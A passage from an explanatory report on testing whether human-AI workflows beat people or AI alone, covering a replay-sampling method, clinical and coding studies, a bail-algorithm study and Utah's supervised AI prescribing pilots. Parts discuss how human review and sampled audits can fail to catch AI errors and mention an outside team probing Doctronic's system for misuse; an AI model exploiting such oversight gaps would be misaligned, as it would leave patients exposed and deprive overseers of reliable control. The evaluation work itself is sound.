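| Both, average × 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.20 | +0.03 |
| Both, better one × 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.08 | +0.19 |

Zanardelli found the same pattern across 480 combinations of margins, penalties and other settings. On hard tasks, where people were assumed to be better than machines, combining the two was the best choice if it raised performance above the average. If it didn't, combining them was the worst choice and lost money on average. Where errors were expensive, a combination that improved performance stayed best on hard tasks even when the machine outperformed people at every level of difficulty. On easy and medium tasks, the machine alone was usually best.

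How the person and machine worked together affected the results more than any other setting, including the size of the multiplying factor. Within a given situation, their combined results also varied less than the results of either alone. Zanardelli suggests this lower variation may be why the combination feels safe, even when it consistently earns nothing.

Much of this follows from how the simulation is set up. A pair that gets its members' average score can never outperform its better member, and its margin is always below the machine's and nearly always below the person's. A pair that multiplies the better member's score has synergy by definition, unless the factor is 1. Zanardelli argues that the results aren't automatic, because the assumptions are about performance and margins while the results are about value after errors. He accepts, though, that value may partly just reflect performance.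 The simulation is still useful for working out how much improvement a firm needs before it is worth paying for both the person and the machine.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, real combinations tended to do a little better than Zanardelli's plain average and worse than HAAS's bonus implies. L3 in HAAS requires supervision for architecture design and debugging, the kind of difficult work where combining people and machines can help or hurt most in Zanardelli's model. Pelechano and colleagues removed fatigue, trust, skill loss and the rules from their model one at a time, but not the bonus. Without it, quality would probably fall most at L3, where 88% of software subtasks and 83% of manufacturing ones are supervised.

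## How can an organisation test whether a mode or a rule is worth keeping?

An organisation that uses mixed work can see the results, but not how the person or the AI would have done alone on the same cases. To find out, it has to give some finished cases to a person and an AI, each working alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calls this a replay. Replays take staff time or computing, and the paper's method, TEAM-DESIGN, chooses which cases to replay on a fixed budget.

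### Two gains that both have to be positive

The method estimates the mixed workflow's average gain over the person alone and over the AI alone. The organisation keeps the workflow only if both gains exceed a minimum it has set. A minimum of zero requires synergy on average. A higher minimum could cover the cost of using both the person and the AI.

1. In a small pilot, the organisation runs all three arrangements on the same cases. This gives a rough estimate of both gains, and shows where the person's or the AI's solo result is hard to predict.
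2. Each remaining case gets two replay chances, one for the person alone and one for the AI alone.
3. The organisation draws the replays at random using those chances.
4. It estimates each gain from all the cases, including those it didn't replay.
5. It keeps the workflow if the lower 95% confidence bounds of both gains are above their minimums.

For each case, the estimate in step 4 is

gain = workflow's result − predicted solo result − (actual solo result − predicted solo result) ÷ replay chance

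The last term applies only to replayed cases. If a case had a 20% chance of being replayed, its correction counts five times, because it represents itself and four similar cases that nobody replayed. The estimate of the average gain is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, but poor predictions make it less precise.

The replay chances in step 2 come from a square-root rule:

replay chance = √[(weight × prediction error) ÷ (budget price × gap² × replay cost)]

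Prediction error is the expected squared error in predicting the solo result. The gap is how far the pilot's estimated gain lies above its minimum. The weights shift replays towards whichever comparison needs more evidence. The budget price is set so that the replays use exactly the budget. Other things being equal, a case that costs four times as much to replay has half the chance of being replayed. The rule also has a floor, so every case has some chance of a replay.

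### An example with 50 hours of staff time

Suppose staff at the subscription company have answered 1,000 customer messages with AI, half of them short and half long. Having the AI answer them again alone costs almost nothing, so the company replays all 1,000 that way. Human-only replays are expensive, and the company has 50 hours for them.

In the pilot, unaided staff answered 90% of long messages correctly but only 50% of short ones, because customers had explained so little in them. If the company uses only these rates to predict whether each answer will be correct, the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for short messages and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for long ones.

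| | Short messages | Long messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 500 | 500 |
| Minutes per human-only replay | 5 | 20 |
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| √(prediction error ÷ minutes) | 0.224 | 0.067 |
| Replay chance | 54.5% | 16.4% |
| Expected replays | 273 | 82 |
| Staff hours | 22.7 | 27.3 |

Replaying 24% of each type would also take 50 hours, but an equally precise estimate at a uniform rate would take about 70 hours. The pilot reduces this saving, because its human-only part alone would take another 42 hours with 100 messages of each type.

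### When simpler sampling does better

An older method, Neyman allocation, also accounts for prediction error and cost, but not for how close each gain is to its minimum. It would give the same replay chances in the example above, because only one comparison costs anything.

The two methods differ when both comparisons are costly. Khosravi and Huo simulated evaluations of a workflow that was in fact better than both alternatives. When one gain was much harder to establish than the other, TEAM-DESIGN reached the right conclusion 77.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% for Neyman allocation. When the two were similarly hard to establish, TEAM-DESIGN was right 39.1% of the time, less often than Neyman allocation (44.4%) or a single replay rate for every case (43.7%).

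TEAM-DESIGN was also tested on real chest X-ray data, with the average scores shifted so that the gain over the AI was small but positive. At a fifth of the cost of full replay, it estimated that gain with about a third less error than Neyman allocation. But the more accurate estimates didn't lead to better decisions. TEAM-DESIGN confirmed the workflow's advantage less often than Neyman allocation in 25 of 36 combinations of budget and floor, and more often in 10. Even with every case replayed, both gains passed only 9% of the time, because there were too few cases to detect such a small advantage.

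A workflow that fails the test may still be better than both alternatives. An organisation that scraps every workflow it can't confirm is better will scrap some good ones, especially if it handles few cases.

### Six clinical settings and a coding benchmark

Khosravi and Huo also reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. The score for each judgement is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so higher is better.

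| Setting | Judgements | Gain over clinician alone | Gain over AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 |
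| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone and lower than the AI alone. The gain over clinicians alone was statistically clear in four settings, and the gap below the AI was about two to three times its standard error in all six. A hospital that compared clinicians with AI only against clinicians without it would have kept all six arrangements. The results come from reader studies rather than everyday practice, and some clinicians may have remembered cases they had seen before.

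The coding benchmark *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite result. In it, 45 students and recent graduates attempted two programming tasks with AI and two without. They solved 31.11% of tasks with AI and 18.89% without it, while the AI alone solved 0.67%. Mixed work therefore gained about 12 percentage points over people alone and about 30 over AI alone.

But Luo and colleagues accepted a task template only if a widely used AI solved at most 5% of trial versions and no leading model solved more than 10%. They also added tedious parts to slow down people working without AI. The benchmark shows that mixed work can beat human-only and AI-only work, but not how often it does so in ordinary programming. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues note that newer ones may solve some of these tasks alone.

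### Getting a fair result for people alone

People who are used to AI may refuse to work without it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 57 software developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. After they submitted a task, a random draw determined whether they could use AI for it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

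METR estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but neither figure is clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true effect is probably larger, because the study is missing the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. A company can avoid some of this bias by choosing tasks to replay from finished work instead of asking for volunteers, as long as staff complete every replay they receive.

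Memory can also distort a replay. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, doctors assessed 30 scans with AI and then, three weeks later, assessed the same scans in a different order without it. Because the unaided session came last, anything the doctors remembered would probably make the AI's benefit look smaller. Giving the replay to a colleague who never saw the case avoids this problem, but then differences between the two people affect the comparison.

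### Testing a forbidden mode without using it

The reasoning behind Khosravi and Huo's method also applies to exclusion rules, although they don't use it for that purpose. A company that bars AI from deciding alone can have AI decide finished cases again and compare its answers with the staff's decisions. Nobody acts on the AI's answers, so the company can test AI-only work without exposing customers to it.

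This is harder when the original decision determined what happened next. When a judge keeps someone in jail, the court never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a partial solution in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between requiring cash bail and releasing people without a deposit. Judges made every decision, and the researchers randomised only whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation.

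In 943 cases, the judge decided without seeing the algorithm's recommendation, and the two differed in 284. In 195 of these, the algorithm recommended bail but the judge didn't require it, so later records show whether bail was needed. In the other 89, the judge required bail but the algorithm recommended against it. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved without bail, but calculating the algorithm's accuracy under the best and worst assumptions gives a range.

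Ben-Michael and colleagues derived the tightest range the data allow. They found that the algorithm's recommendations didn't clearly improve the judge's decisions, and that the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. The county could learn this without letting the algorithm decide cases on its own.

### A supervised trial of AI prescribing

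An organisation needs a live trial to learn how patients behave when they deal only with AI, and whether staff notice the AI's failures in time, because replays can't show either. Utah is running several such trials under a programme that lets the state temporarily waive particular rules.

Utah's agreement with the company Doctronic covers AI renewal of prescriptions for long-term conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out a 12-month waiver that either side can end at any time. Patients must consent and can ask for a doctor, pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor, and the company remains liable for harm. The AI can't start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs.

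A similar trial by the company Legion covers psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce describes the trial's stages. Nolla Health's trial lets AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes that trial's stages.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests; must agree with more than 98% | First 100 patients |
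| Doctor reviews after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests; must agree with more than 99% | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Doctor reviews only a sample | 5–10% each month | Monthly | Weekly |

Legion's pass marks are useful because a company that chooses its standard after seeing the results can always find one it meets. Doctronic's early results show how much the choice of measure matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them approved.

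The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favour, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Doctors sometimes disagree with one another too, so an organisation should also measure how often they agree. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for its medical board report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

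High agreement between reviewers and an AI can also mean that the reviewers aren't checking its work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the AI with its measured error rate. If the AI is known to make mistakes and a reviewer never overrules it, that reviewer isn't checking its work properly.

After seven months, Doctronic was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal, so no patient had received a prescription from AI alone. The doctors' corrections do, however, indicate what the AI would have issued. In an earlier update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence yet of benefits.

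### Why a clean trial may still miss a rare disaster

If Legion completed both review stages without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1 in 400, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of cases. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be an 88% chance of no serious harm in a trial of 1,250 requests. The pass marks don't solve this problem, because an AI could disagree with doctors nine times in 1,000 and still pass, even if one of the nine was a dangerous mistake.

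When serious harm is rare, showing that AI is safer than doctors takes a very large number of cases. If doctors caused serious harm in 2 of every 10,000 prescription renewals and AI in 1, a standard trial would need about 235,000 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking a small sample afterwards can easily miss rare mistakes. If AI made two serious mistakes in 20,000 renewals and a doctor reviewed a random 10%, the chance of finding at least one would be 19%.

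An organisation can learn more from deliberately difficult test cases, and from grading each disagreement by how much harm it could have caused. Utah grades disagreements this way, and an outside team looked for ways to misuse Doctronic's system. The team found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, so such tests can't cover everything. Excluding the most dangerous cases, as Utah does with controlled drugs, limits the damage from unforeseen failures.

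### When a live trial would be unsafe or unlawful

Reviewing decisions afterwards protects people only if there is time to undo a mistake. A doctor who checks acne prescriptions every day can stop most bad ones before they do much damage. The same arrangement would be reckless for a drug that can kill with one dose. When mistakes can't be undone, an organisation should use only replays, or require approval before any decision takes effect, even though it will learn less about AI-only work.

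People affected by a trial may also disagree about its safety. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic trial. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That reason will no longer apply when the second phase begins.

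Good safeguards don't exempt a trial from a legal ban, and permission from one authority may not be enough. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. But the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, and she questions whether Nolla's system needed federal approval as a medical device.

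### Permanent bans, review dates and autonomy caps

No study has compared how much organisations learn under these three kinds of rule. The comparison below is reasoning from how each one works.

| Rule | What daily work reveals | What it leaves unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent ban | Results of the permitted modes | How the forbidden mode would do, unless someone chooses to replay cases |
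| Ban with a review date | The same | The same, but the date gives someone a reason to collect evidence |
| Autonomy cap | Results of AI alone on cases below the cap | How AI alone would do on riskier cases |

A permanent ban makes most sense when a single failure would be intolerable, or when no affordable test could show that failures are rare enough. For most office work, a ban with a review date would be better, provided the company also pays for replays. Otherwise, the reviewers will have the same evidence as when they adopted the ban.

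An autonomy cap produces evidence fastest because AI is already working alone on some cases. But success on routine refund requests doesn't show that AI can handle disputed ones, so the company would need to replay cases above the cap before raising it. It would also need to check decisions below the cap. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes using the AI's confidence to choose which decisions to check, while keeping the share of errors that escape review below a set limit. The company could also check a few confident decisions at random, in case the AI has become confidently wrong about something new.

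The review date should depend on how quickly cases accumulate. A team with 100 cases a month may need years to learn what a larger team learns in weeks. Smaller gains also take longer to establish, since a gain half as large requires about four times as many cases. A new model is a reason to review sooner, because it can change how much a rule reduces performance, as the fact-checking estimates showed.
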